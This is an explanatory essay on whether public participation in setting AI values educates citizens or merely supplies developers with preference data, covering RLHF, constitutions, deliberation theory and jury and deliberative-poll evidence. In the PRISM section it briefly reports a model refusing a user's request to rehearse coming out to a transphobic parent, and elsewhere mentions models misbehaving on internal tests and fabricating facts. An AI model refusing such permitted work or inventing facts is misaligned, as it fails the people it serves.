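# Public participation in setting AI values: civic education or data collection?

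## What does it mean for the public to help set an AI system's values?

Public participation in setting AI values means asking people outside the AI companies how AI systems ought to behave. Companies have paid people to compare chatbot answers, surveyed them about contested topics and let them vote on draft rules. Researchers and governments have also brought groups of citizens together to discuss such questions at length. All of these exercises concern value-setting, which means deciding how an AI system should behave where people reasonably disagree and building that decision into the system. Value-setting covers questions such as whether a chatbot should take sides when a user asks about immigration and how explicit it may be when a user asks for erotic fiction, but not whether it should get the date of an election right.

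Making models more capable does not settle such questions. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, argues that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where success is objective, but cannot determine which trade-offs to make in ethics. People have to make those choices, and so far the people making them have mostly worked for the developers.

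Inviting the public to help set an AI system's values could be a form of civic education, in which people gain knowledge, skills, confidence or concern for others that helps them take part in public decisions. It could also be a way for the developer to collect data it needs anyway.

### How a language model gets its behaviour

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, and it learns the statistical patterns in that writing. This stage is called pretraining. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026), an essay comparing AI models with judges, gives the example of "Once upon a", which a model will probably complete with "time". A pretrained model can also produce a recipe for methamphetamine if that is the most likely continuation. Pretraining leaves open which of several plausible answers the model should give. Developers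 settle that later, in post-training, using human comparisons of answers, written principles and their own specifications.

With human comparisons, people rank several answers to the same question from best to worst. A separate reward model learns from those rankings to score answers roughly as the people did. The developer then tunes the language model to produce answers that score highly. Argilla's *Collecting comparison data*, a guide for users of a data-labelling tool, describes this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The recorded choices are preference data, and they serve as a training signal, which is information that developers use to adjust a model during training. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on the method, describes preferences as "what we reach for when there is no right answer", as when someone asks which of two poems is better. It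 also calls them an imperfect way of posing the problem.

A constitution, in this field, is a written list of principles that a developer uses to train a model. People have their say mainly when they draft this text, and a model then ranks possible answers in their place. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the California Law Review, describes how Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used an early and fairly short constitution. Automated feedback rewarded answers that fitted the principles and penalised answers that did not. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 is much longer and gives reasons for its principles. Anthropic reports that Claude uses this text to generate training material, including sample conversations and rankings of possible answers.

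A developer's specification overlaps with a constitution. OpenAI's Model Spec is a published document stating how its models should behave. OpenAI wrote it mainly for employees, users and policymakers, who need something definite to argue about, whereas Anthropic wrote its constitution primarily for Claude to learn from. The Model Spec contains hard rules that no user can override, and defaults that a user or business customer can change. The defaults matter a good deal for value-setting because they govern every conversation in which nobody has asked for anything different. OpenAI trains its models towards the document and tests them against it, using different techniques for different kinds of behaviour, and admits that the models do not yet fully comply.

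### Where members of the public can enter

Paid raters have the least conspicuous role. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 says that the company works with data-work platforms whose workers do "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. These workers are members of the public in the sense that they are not Anthropic's staff, but the company engages them to improve a product, and people would not normally call their work democracy.

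Survey respondents may do nearly the same task under a different name. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries. They ranked four candidate answers to each question OpenAI had selected and explained their choices, but they did not review the Model Spec itself. OpenAI's researchers looked for places where the rankings and the Spec differed, then drafted changes. After an internal review, the company adopted some of the changes, postponed others and set the rest aside.

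People can also vote on proposed rules. Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to draft a "public constitution" on Polis, an online platform where participants vote on short statements. One of Anthropic's stated motives was the "outsized role" that developers otherwise play in selecting a model's values. Participants judged general principles rather than the particular answers that raters see.

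A mini-public requires more of its members. It is a group of citizens, usually chosen by lot to resemble the population, that studies an issue and gives its judgment. Members are selected much as jurors are, and like jurors they are expected to hear evidence before they make up their minds. Finally, members of the public could have a formal say, which OpenAI's survey respondents did not. This means that the developer has committed in advance to follow their decision, or cannot act without their consent.

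It also matters when the public takes part. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) identifies the points in an AI system's development where a collective decision would make sense. The first is whether to build the system for a given use at all, and later ones include how to collect and label data, how to design the model and what to train it to achieve. A person who ranks finished answers takes part after a developer has made most of these decisions. Bachmann and colleagues concede that some of them, such as the technical details of a model's design, are poorly suited to a public vote, but point out that the public may still care about properties that depend on the design, such as bias or energy use.

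### What taking part can produce

Any of these roles might yield data for the developer, understanding for the participant, or legitimacy for the resulting rule. Each outcome is worth testing for separately, because an exercise that achieves one can look from the outside as if it achieved all three.

A changed model, or at least a changed specification that the developer then trains towards, shows that participation has produced useful data. A large dataset that changes neither may still help researchers, but it has not set any values. Participants show better understanding if they know more about the issue after taking part than before, or can fairly describe a view they reject. Finding this out requires asking them questions before and after they take part, because a count of participants doesn't measure what they learned.

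Legitimacy is harder to observe. It can mean a rule-maker's right to make a rule or people's belief in that right. In either sense, a legitimate rule is one that people who did not take part have reason to accept, even if they would have chosen differently. Participants' satisfaction is weak evidence of this, since people may think well of a process simply because it included them. OpenAI names greater legitimacy as a key goal of its survey, but concedes that a procedure with many automated parts may not provide enough of it, because people find such parts hard to interpret.

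### One ranking, followed through

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) is a dataset drawn from participants in OpenAI's survey. One of its questions is whether a universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, would help the US economy. Suppose a rater sees two answers. Answer A sets out arguments on both sides and cites pilot schemes. Answer B argues that a basic income would help. She prefers A and clicks on it.

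In the simplest case, her choice adds one row to the developer's file, containing the question, the text of A in a column headed "chosen", and the text of B in a column headed "rejected". PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, uses these column names in its documentation for datasets of this type. The row does not record why she chose A. She may have valued its balance or its evidence, or she may oppose a basic income and have disliked B's conclusion. The reason matters for training because a preference for balance should carry over to a question about gun control, but a dislike of basic income should not.

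CoVal was designed to capture the missing reasons. After ranking the answers, participants rated six ready-made criteria on a scale from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"), and could add their own. On basic income, they wanted evidence from real pilots, arguments for and against, and a serious discussion of whether people would work less. They marked down any hint that poorer people are lazy. One criterion asked for neutrality unless the evidence was overwhelming. Hitzig and colleagues released the full set of criteria, including those that conflict, and a pruned version that keeps at most four compatible criteria per question. They say the pruned version often reflects the dominant perspectives among the participants. It leaves out the exception for overwhelming evidence.

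This is a much better file, though it is not clear that the rater is much better informed. She may have learned something about basic income from the answers, if they were accurate, and writing down a criterion may have shown her what she wants from a chatbot. But nobody else saw the criteria she wrote, so each has only her own rating, and she heard from no one who preferred B.

For her to learn more, the organisers would have to add a briefing that people on both sides regard as fair, a conversation with some of those who chose B, and a chance to rank the answers again. It would also help to tell her later what became of her ranking. For her to decide anything, she would instead need to vote on the rule itself (whether the chatbot should ever take sides on economic policy) and be able to propose a rule that the developer had not thought of. The developer would also have to commit to the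 result beforehand. These changes could let her decide the rule without teaching her anything more about basic income.

### Counting preferences and exchanging reasons

The rating task in this example is a form of aggregation, which means combining individual preferences by a rule, such as counting votes, without requiring discussion. Social choice theory is the branch of mathematics and economics that studies such rules. Bachmann and colleagues recommend it for AI because it lets people state in advance what conditions a fair procedure must meet and then check whether a given procedure meets them. They observe that developers already combine conflicting preferences, usually without saying so.

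Aggregation is a real form of democracy, and elections are an example of it. A vote counts the same whether or not the voter speaks well, has a free weekend or enjoys debate, and a secret ballot protects people whose views are unpopular. Voting also works with millions of participants.

Its weakness is that the result depends on the options and the counting rule as well as on what people want. Suppose 100 people rank three answers to the basic income question: one in favour, one against and one balanced. Forty rank them in favour, balanced, against. Thirty-five rank them against, balanced, in favour. The remaining 25 rank them balanced, in favour, against. If the developer counts only first choices, the answer in favour wins with 40. If the developer compares the answers two at a time, the balanced one wins, beating the answer in favour by 60 to 40 and the answer against by 65 to 35. The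 rankings are the same in both counts, so the choice of rule decides how the chatbot behaves, and raters do not usually make that choice.

Deliberation is informed discussion in which people weigh reasons and may change their minds. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) traces the idea to the philosopher John Rawls's account of public reason and above all to Jürgen Habermas, who held that in good discussion the better argument prevails over coercion and bargaining power. Deliberation appeals to supporters of democracy because the majority must explain its decision to the minority, and because a preference based on a factual mistake has some chance of being corrected before it affects the decision. According to research by Michael Neblo and colleagues, which the paper cites, people are more willing to deliberate than sceptics tend to assume.

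*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) names equal voice, mutual respect and reasoned justification as the values of a deliberative procedure, and warns that they may clash with people's revealed preference for validation and for avoiding conflict. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to use preference data to support deliberation. A rater who rewards the answer that flatters her opinion has expressed a valid preference, but it pulls the model away from what a good discussion requires.

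Still, the two ideas combine easily. Members of a mini-public commonly talk first and vote at the end, and their votes are data. A rating task could include a briefing and other people's reasons. Whether an exercise achieves civic education, data collection, both or neither therefore depends on how its organisers design it and what they measure.

### Who decides

Decision-making power is a separate question from both. Voters in a referendum can bind a government without having studied the issue, while a panel can study a subject for weeks and reach a careful judgment that nobody acts on.

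People can also influence an AI system's values without having the power to decide them. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes Anthropic's dialogues with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. One session, with scholars of neuroscience and character formation, led the company to try giving Claude a tool that returns a short reminder of its ethical commitments in the middle of a task. Claude then misbehaved markedly less often on several internal tests, though Anthropic is still working out how much of the effect comes from the reminder and how much from the pause. The participants were invited thinkers and practitioners, not a cross-section of the public, and they had no vote. Anthropic says it hopes the conversations "might inform" the constitution.

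In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Yang and Delgado (2024) summarise a study they carried out with two co-authors, covering 80 research articles that reported using participatory methods to design AI. The study placed participation on a scale from "consult" through "include" and "collaborate" to "own". In 85% of the projects, the participants' role was to supply preferences. Only 10% gave them a say in how the underlying model worked, and 5% allowed them to conclude that AI was the wrong solution. Most of the projects concentrated on user interfaces, so the figures are a poor guide to how chatbot developers behave. They do show that designers who set out to involve people often kept the larger decisions for themselves.

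## Does taking part in decisions educate people?

For more than a century before anyone collected good evidence, political theorists believed that making public decisions educates the people who make them. Alexis de Tocqueville, a French aristocrat who toured the United States in the 1830s, made an early version of this argument about juries. He attributed the "practical intelligence and political good sense" of Americans mainly to their long experience of juries in civil cases. In *Trial by Jury Considered As A Political Institution*, a passage from his book on American democracy, he says he does not know whether juries help the people who bring a lawsuit, but he is certain that they benefit the jurors, who learn the law from the lawyers, the judge's advice and even the passions of the two sides. A defender of public input into AI could likewise argue that it benefits the participants, without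 having to show that it improves the model.

### Mill's school of public spirit

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill stated the claim more fully in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). Most people, he argues, spend their days on routine work that satisfies daily wants and does not draw their thoughts beyond themselves and their families. They have little reason to read serious books and seldom meet anyone much better educated. Public duties make up for some of this. A juror or parish officer has to master unfamiliar business, usually alongside people who are more used to it. He also has "to weigh interests not his own" and to decide by some rule other than what suits him. Mill values this moral training above the intellectual kind. He thinks someone who never gets it comes to see a neighbour only as a rival, because the two have never worked on anything together.

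Ranking chatbot answers alone at home doesn't obviously count as this kind of training, because the task doesn't require raters to consider anyone else's interests.

Mill offers little evidence. He infers that ordinary Athenians, who sat in the popular courts and the assembly, had a high intellectual level from the quality of the speeches addressed to them, but those speeches may reflect the orators' abilities more than the audience's. He concedes that jury and parish service teach much less than the Athenian institutions did, because fewer people serve and they do so rarely. In his next chapter, he argues that some peoples are not yet fit to take part in government and must first learn obedience, under a military despot if necessary. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people learn to govern by governing.

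He also says that participation strengthens character most when the person is, or expects to become, a citizen with the same privileges as any other. He adds that it discourages people to have to "plead from outside the door to the arbiters of their destiny". OpenAI's survey respondents were in this position because they had no vote, and the company remained free to set aside their rankings.

### Pateman's argument from the workplace

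By the middle of the twentieth century, many theorists of democracy had given up on Mill's hopes. Surveys had found that most citizens took little interest in politics and that authoritarian attitudes were widespread, particularly among poorer people. The Weimar Republic, which had high mass participation, had collapsed into fascism. More participation therefore looked dangerous to these theorists, and they preferred the economist Joseph Schumpeter's 1940s definition of democracy as a competition among leaders for votes.

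Fung (2007), in *Democratic Theory and Political Science*, calls this kind of view minimal. Elections give the winners the right to rule until the next election. They protect citizens' liberty because voters can throw out a government that violates it. They demand little time or knowledge from voters, and the system can work without voters becoming better citizens.

Carole Pateman, a British political theorist, attacked this consensus in *Participation and Democratic Theory* (1970). She argued that apathy is concentrated among people of low social and economic status, whereas it should be about equally common in every class if it were simply part of human nature. She suspected that institutions were responsible, since people who spend their working lives in places where they decide nothing have little chance to learn that they could. She therefore made education the "major function" of participation,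 and counted the development of each person's abilities as an output of a democratic system, alongside its policies.

Suppose a factory lets its machinists settle their own shifts. On Pateman's account, a machinist who joins in gets practice in making a case, listening to colleagues who need different hours and living with the outcome. If the rota changes partly because of what she said, she gains a sense of political efficacy, the feeling that her own actions can affect what an institution does. That makes her more likely to speak up about something larger, such as investment, or to go to a council meeting, where she gets more practice. Pateman calls such a system self-sustaining because participation develops the skills and confidence it requires. She also expects participation to bind people together and make them more willing to accept collective decisions, though she treats these effects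 as secondary.

Pateman accepts that one voter among 35 million will never have much influence on a national result. She hopes that voters with experience of making decisions closer to home would be better judges of their representatives.

Pateman defines participation as an equal share in making the decision, and she doesn't call a workplace democratic just because its supervisors are friendly. Yet she concludes from studies of industry that fairly small changes in who has authority may be enough to raise people's sense of efficacy, and she expects well-run companies to make such changes for efficiency. This is awkward for her argument because, if a limited say can make people feel effective, an organisation can produce that feeling while keeping control of everything important, and the feeling will then be partly mistaken.

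Pateman's later work sets a stricter standard for how much power participants should have. In *Participatory Democracy Revisited*, a lecture published in 2012, she argues that people learn to participate by participating, and complains that mini-publics give them little opportunity because an organiser invites only a few citizens, who meet for a limited period and then disband. She prefers participatory budgeting as the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre first practised it. Each year, every resident had the right to debate and vote on spending priorities in a neighbourhood assembly, and to elect the representatives who turned those priorities into the city's investment plan. She is less sure about her original example, the workplace. In Pateman and Smith (2019), *Reflecting on Fifty Years of Democratic Theory*, she says that the kind of employment she described in 1970 barely exists any more,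 though she still considers employment a vast undemocratic area of life.

### Workers and designers as each other's teachers

In the 1970s, Scandinavian trade unions began to try something close to Pateman's programme because employers were introducing computerised planning and machine control. The unions suspected that whoever designed these systems would also decide how their members worked. Early in the decade, the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union began working with Kristen Nygaard, a computer scientist who had co-invented the programming language Simula. The researchers first planned to study the new systems and write reports for the union, but they realised that reports would not give the members any more influence. Instead, local union branches investigated the technology in their own plants and worked out what to demand. The project produced teaching material for union courses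 and helped bring about agreements that gave employees information about new systems and a say in their introduction.

A later project, UTOPIA, had workers help design a system as well as negotiate over one. It ran from 1981 to 1985 and brought the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union together with researchers in Stockholm and Aarhus. The union's members included the typographers who arranged columns of text and pictures into newspaper pages by hand. Computers were about to take over this work, and the software then on sale threatened to make the typographers' skill worthless. The project's goal was to design software that a skilled typographer could use as a tool.

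Neither the designers nor the typographers could have specified the page-layout system alone. The designers did not know how a typographer judges that a page is balanced or rescues a layout when a late story comes in, and the typographers did not know what computers would soon be able to do. The designers began with diagrams and formal descriptions, which meant little to the typographers. So the group built mock-ups out of plywood, cardboard and paper, and the typographers acted out making a page on them, stopping where something felt wrong. One famous mock-up was an empty cardboard box labelled "desktop laser printer", made when few people had seen one. By pretending to use the box, a typographer could learn how the printer would change her working day, and a designer watching her could learn what the printer needed to do.

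Designers in this tradition call the exchange mutual learning. By contrast, Yang and Delgado found that participants in most "participatory" AI projects only supplied preferences. The typographers had never used screens like these, so they would have had little basis for answering a questionnaire about which ones they liked. They learned from the mock-ups, and so could give the designers better information. Data collection and education can evidently go together, at least when a small number of people work on a job that some of them know well.

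The typographers could also use what they learned, because a Swedish law in force since 1977 obliged employers to negotiate with unions before making major changes at work. UTOPIA's practical success was modest, however. The Stockholm newspaper Aftonbladet tried out the resulting system, but it never sold widely. The project had also not represented the journalists, who had their own interest in who laid out the pages. The evidence that people learned is plausible, but it comes mostly from the designers' own accounts and not from a before-and-after test.

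### Elster's objection

The Norwegian theorist Jon Elster considers it self-defeating to justify politics by what it does for the participants. In *The Market and the Forum*, Elster (1986) accepts that people may get a great deal out of political activity, but argues that they get it as a by-product of trying to achieve something else and lose it if they make it their main purpose. In *States that are essentially by-products*, he uses the title phrase for states that can come about only through actions taken for other ends. Falling asleep is a familiar example, since trying hard to do it keeps people awake.

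Elster gives the example of chess players, who may love an elegant game but can play one only if they are trying to win. His political example is Chartism, the British working-class movement of the 1830s and 1840s that campaigned for a People's Charter including votes for all men. In 1980, when someone asked the historian E. P. Thompson whether a rally in Trafalgar Square would have any impact, he answered that this was not really the point, and that Chartism had been "terribly good for the Chartists, although they never got the Charter". Elster replies that no Chartist would have talked like that. The Chartists believed they might get the Charter, and they gained their self-respect by fighting for it in earnest.

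Elster argues that it is incoherent for the founders of an institution to publicly justify it by its educational benefits. He does not object to Tocqueville, who observed such benefits in American institutions from a distance, after they had appeared. In *Publicity and Secrecy in Juries*, Elster concludes that the jury's good effect on jurors cannot serve as a public defence of the jury system, whether or not the effect exists. Jurors who thought the trial was for their own improvement would have less reason to worry about the verdict, and the defendant would have good reason to object.

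An AI company would face the same difficulty if it convened citizens to discuss chatbot rules mainly for the citizens' own civic benefit. Admitting this would leave participants with little reason to work hard on the rules, but keeping quiet about it would mislead them.

However, this objection counts only against making education the main public purpose of a process. Organisers can still give people a real decision and add, as a further reason for doing so, that they will probably learn from it. Hospitals openly let junior doctors treat patients partly so that the doctors learn, and the doctors still try to cure the patients because they are really ill. Pateman can make a similar reply, since she defines participation as including a share in the decision. The objection still applies to her, though, because she also wrote that the case for democracy rests primarily on its human results. Joseph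 Chan and David Miller challenged Elster's critique in 1991, and Miller has elsewhere defended the educative potential of politics as a side-effect that counts in democracy's favour, according to *On behalf of "the participation of the people"*.

The objection also fits some kinds of learning better than others. Pupils in a civics class can learn how a bill passes even though they know that no law depends on them. Self-respect and a sense of efficacy are harder to teach this way, because a person has no good reason to feel effective after taking part in something she knows had no effect. In 1969 the American planning critic Sherry Arnstein had taken the harsher view that education without power is not participation at all.

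### Why the effect is hard to measure

Fung proposes a general standard: a theory of democracy recommends institutions for the sake of certain values, and needs revision if those institutions turn out not to serve them. The participatory theory rests its case on results, so results can refute it, but for a long time hardly anybody could test it. Perry Deess and John Gastil, writing in The Jury Expert, a publication for trial lawyers and consultants, recall that Pateman and the political scientist Jane Mansbridge both doubted whether anyone could design a suitable test. Mansbridge was inclined to believe that participation makes better citizens, but she worried in a 1999 essay that changes in character come slowly and subtly, and that social scientists have only blunt instruments for detecting them.

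One way round this is to ask the participants. *Participant Accounts of Political Transformation* (Knobloch and Gastil, 2013) examines what people say about how public participation changed them. Such accounts can suggest what to look for, but people who have just given up a weekend have a motive to believe that it did them good. Deess and Gastil compare these self-reports to smokers' insistence that they can quit tomorrow.

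Self-selection is a worse problem, because it can produce an apparent effect even when everyone answers honestly. Suppose a survey finds that 60% of employees with a say in decisions at work go to political meetings, compared with 40% of other employees. Having a say at work would seem to have raised attendance by 20 percentage points. But if the same two groups had attended at rates of 59% and 39% before any of them had a say at work, it had no effect. In that case, confident, talkative people already went to meetings and later got jobs where colleagues listened to them.

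A one-time survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, but a panel survey, which questions the same people again later, has a better chance. Adman (2008), in *Does workplace experience enhance political participation?*, used a nationally representative Swedish panel to test whether people who practise civic skills and democratic decision-making at work become more active in politics. He found no effect. Adman argues that earlier studies, which had supported Pateman, probably overestimated the effect because they relied on one-time surveys.

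This seriously weakens the part of the theory that Pateman stressed most. Her defenders can point out that a panel study detects only changes between its surveys, so it could miss lessons that an employee had learned years before. They can also say that ordinary Swedish workplaces were never the fully democratic ones she had in mind, and she conceded in 1970 that she lacked good examples of those. But this second defence abandons her suggestion that small changes at work might be enough. It also implies that a developer's one-off consultation could not educate people, because only a thoroughly democratic institution could.

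### What people keep after a deliberation ends

People can learn a lot during a well-run process. In 2004 the government of British Columbia set up a Citizens' Assembly of 160 people, chosen largely by lot, to consider how the Canadian province should elect its legislature. According to Fung, they met every other weekend over about a year, studied electoral systems and simulated the results each would produce. Attendance was around 94%. They voted by 123 to 31 for the single transferable vote, a form of proportional representation. Pateman has doubts about mini-publics but accepts that ordinary citizens mastered technical questions in such cases. However, the learning did not spread far beyond the assembly. She reports that when the proposal went to a referendum in 2005, just over 40% of the electorate knew nothing about either the assembly or the voting system it had chosen.

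People may know more at the end of an assembly, but that knowledge may not last or change how they behave. Organisers can study whether it does either with a Deliberative Poll, a mini-public whose members answer the same survey before and after briefing and discussion and can be contacted again later. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) followed the participants in one such poll, America in One Room, for more than a year.

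The organisers brought 523 registered voters to a hotel in Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. A politically mixed committee had checked the briefing materials for balance. Participants discussed the economy, immigration, the environment, health care and foreign policy in moderated groups of about 13, and questioned panels of experts. A control group of 844 people took essentially the same surveys without attending. At the outset, 26 of the 47 policy proposals sharply divided Republicans and Democrats. On 20 of those 26, the two parties' average positions moved significantly closer over the weekend, while the control group hardly changed.

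Fishkin and colleagues tracked these opinions by combining the answers on the 26 divisive proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The participants' averages were as follows.

| Issue | Before the weekend | At its end | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
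| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| All five | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

Views on health care held, but most of the large shifts in opinion were gone by the following summer. After Fishkin and colleagues accounted for changes in the control group, the long-term effect on opinions seemed to disappear. They do not think this matters for public consultation, because a government or company that wants considered opinions can record them while the arguments are fresh. The weekend can therefore produce good data about policy even if participants learn very little that lasts.

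About a year after the event, however, participants differed significantly from the control group in how they intended to vote, and later in how they actually voted. Fishkin and colleagues collected public voting records as well as asking people. They attribute the difference to a rise in political engagement, an underlying trait they infer from several survey measures. So people may forget the details of a health plan and still become more inclined to follow politics, which is roughly what Mill and Pateman would have hoped for.

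The discussions may not have caused these changes, because people who agree to spend a weekend discussing policy with strangers may already be growing more interested in politics. Surveying a control group beforehand will not fully reveal this. A change in someone's choice of candidate is also not necessarily a gain in civic ability. Higher turnout or closer attention to public affairs would be better evidence of such a gain.

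### Jurors and later voting

Juries offer a way around self-selection, because courts summon people, many of whom would not have volunteered. Deess, Gastil and their collaborators collected the names of 13,237 jurors from court files in eight US counties and matched 8,614 of them to voting records covering roughly five years before and after jury service. For comparison, they used jurors who had also been summoned and seated but never deliberated because their trials ended early, for instance when the two sides settled out of court.

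The effect appeared only among people who had seldom voted before and who served on a criminal jury. Their later voting rate rose by 4.3 percentage points if the jury reached a verdict, although this estimate was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. It rose by 6.8 points, a statistically significant increase, if the jury was hung, meaning that it could not agree on some or all of the charges. Each additional charge against the defendant added another 1.3 points. Deess and Gastil compare the effect in size to that of a semester of compulsory high school civics. Voting did not change among people who served on civil juries, the kind that Tocqueville had credited with the political good sense of Americans.

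These effects are modest and appear in one group out of four, though the researchers had expected infrequent voters to benefit most. It is also uncertain whether Pateman's mechanism produces them. Two panel surveys covering 2,410 jurors found that deliberating on a jury improved several civic attitudes, including confidence in fellow citizens and public institutions, but did not raise jurors' sense of political efficacy. If jurors become more likely to vote without feeling more politically effective, something else must be the cause, perhaps a sense of duty.

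Voting is a narrow measure of how jury service changes people. Douglas Green, a trial consultant who responded to the study, was sure from experience that it does change them, but expected the changes to show up outside voting records, such as when a juror later agrees to lead a Bible study group. Mansbridge has a similar worry. But this defence makes the claim that participation educates people nearly impossible to refute.

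### Does the decision have to be real?

Elster's argument implies that people should gain most when they believe something besides their own improvement is at stake. The political theorist Benjamin Barber holds a similar view. As Fung summarises it, people take political discussion much less seriously if they do not go on to decide anything.

The jury study gives this some support. Alternates, who sit through the trial in case a juror drops out but do not join the deliberation, showed no significant change in voting. The effect was largest for members of hung juries. These juries had deliberated for about nine hours on average, compared with four for juries that reached a verdict, and 79% of them had asked the judge for help. Like the Chartists, their members seem to have gained something from trying, even though they did not get what they wanted.

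But the estimates are too imprecise to be strong evidence. Alternates gained an estimated 2.2 points, compared with 4.3 for jurors who reached a verdict, and the margin of error on each figure is larger than the gap between them. Alternates also had neither the discussion nor the power to decide, so even a clear difference would not show which of the two mattered. And civil jurors decide real cases, sometimes with a great deal of money at stake, without any measurable effect on their voting.

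America in One Room is harder to reconcile with a strict version of the claim, because its participants had no power to decide anything and their voting still differed a year later. Elster could answer that he never required a binding decision, only a serious purpose beyond self-improvement, and that working out what the country should do about immigration before a presidential election is serious enough. That seems right, but it means that people can learn from an advisory exercise, provided they care about the question and have not been misled about what will happen to their answer.

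Neither study varied the stakes while keeping everything else the same, as a proper test would need to. An AI developer could run one fairly easily. It would randomly assign volunteers to one of two discussions with the same briefing, moderators and question about how a chatbot should behave. It would promise to adopt one group's rule, tell the other group that it would take their views into account, and keep its word to both. A year later it would ask what each group remembered and whether they had taken part in anything else since.

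## How do people's judgments become a training signal?

Training adjusts a model to raise or lower a number, so a developer has to turn people's opinions into numbers before training on them. Developers usually ask people which of two answers they prefer. In 2023 Anthropic tried having people vote on written principles instead, and had a model compare the answers. Both methods lose some of the information in people's opinions.

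### From a choice to a score

Developers who train on comparisons mostly rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a score. If answer A has the score a and answer B has the score b, the probability that a person prefers A is:

P(A preferred to B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Here e is the constant 2.718. Only the gap between the scores matters, since adding the same amount to both leaves the probability where it was. Rearranging the formula gives the gap directly:

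a − b = ln(P / (1 − P))

Suppose 100 raters see the two answers about a universal basic income, and 70 prefer the balanced one, A. The scores that make those choices most likely set P to 0.7, which puts A's score ahead by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A 90% majority would have put it ahead by about 2.2.

The 30 people who preferred B made this gap smaller, but it doesn't show who they were or what they objected to. They might all be poor or have nothing in common. The gap would also be 0.85 if all 100 raters were nearly indifferent, each with a 70% chance of picking A. Every choice counts equally, whether the rater found A insulting or clicked at random to finish the batch.

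The formula also assumes that every answer has a place on a single scale. Suppose a third of the raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The formula fits these rankings best when all three answers get the same score, which wrongly predicts an even split on every pair.

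A minority can lose far more at the next stage, when the developer tunes the language model towards high-scoring answers. The standard method penalizes the tuned model for moving far from the original. The developer sets the strength of this penalty, usually written β, and most raters have never heard of it. If the original model was equally likely to give A or B, the ideal tuned model gives them in a ratio of e^((a − b)/β) to 1. When β is 1, that ratio is 7 to 3, the same as the vote. Lowering β to 0.1 raises it to (7/3)¹⁰ to 1, or roughly 4,800 to 1, so the people who wanted B will almost never get it.

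### What people ask for in their own words

PRISM, a dataset released in 2024, gives some idea of what the scores leave out. For it, 1,500 people across 75 countries answered a survey and gave feedback on more than 8,000 live conversations with 21 language models. In response to one survey question, they described in two to five sentences of their own how an AI model should always behave. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) sorted the answers by the values they expressed.

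Truthfulness was the most requested value, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. But the people who wanted the truth disagreed about how a model should find it. Some wanted it to set out all sides so they could make up their own minds. Others wanted reliable sources, preferably backed by expert consensus, or trusted peer review and fact-checking. Still others wanted a model that would say unpopular things and ignore political correctness. A model that follows the medical consensus on vaccines will please someone who asked for reliable sources, but may look censored to someone who asked for unpopular truths. One PRISM participant dismissed accurate replies about COVID vaccines as propaganda.

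People disagreed on other matters. About 15% brought up whether a model should seem human. Of these, 57% wanted it to, 33% did not, and the rest had mixed feelings. Among the 11% who mentioned guardrails, meaning limits on what a model will say or help with, 65% were in favour and 23% against. One opponent had tried to rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent, and the model had refused to play the parent.

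Many people also attached conditions, for example that a model should not be abusive unless a user explicitly asks for it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that paired comparisons cannot capture such conditions, but this claim seems too strong. A reward model scores an answer together with the question, so with enough comparisons it could learn that people dislike insults in general but accept them in a comedy roast. It cannot learn that two people who type the same question want different answers unless the developer includes who is asking in its input. The disagreements about guardrails and human-likeness are therefore harder to handle than the conditions.

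Comparisons can work against factual accuracy, the value that people mention most. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked a random sample of 50 PRISM conversations and found factual claims in 12 of them. Nine of the 12 contained at least one error, and in two cases the user had picked the reply with the most mistakes. Two cases don't establish a pattern, but people can only reward accuracy when they recognise it. Another participant, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing a model until they caught it making things up. Better-informed raters produce better data about accuracy, so the developer has a selfish reason to care about what raters know.

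The percentages are rough. The answers averaged 40 words, and someone who did not mention truthfulness may have taken it for granted. All the participants were English-speaking crowdworkers. Two people who coded the same sample of answers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The participants' own sentences still show the conflicts plainly.

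### Asking 1,002 Americans for rules

Written rules might keep some of what comparisons lose, since a rule can include a condition or a reason. This was the appeal of the experiment described in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), which Huang, Siddarth and colleagues ran for Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project. They recruited 1,002 US adults through the survey company PureSpectrum and aimed to match the population on age, gender, income and geography. They could not do the same for race because they depended on the company's tools for tracking demographics.

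The website, which ran a modified version of Polis, told participants that the process would result in rules for training an AI chatbot. They could agree with, disagree with or pass on statements such as "The AI should be as helpful to the user as possible". Once they had voted on at least 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, they could add their own for others to vote on. The minimum helped to reduce duplicates and nonsense.

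Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Huang and colleagues report an average of 34 votes per person, but 38,252 votes from 1,002 participants is an average of about 38. They may have divided by the number of statements instead, which does give 34. By either figure, a typical participant voted on a small fraction of the statements, and the process did not include a vote on the finished constitution.

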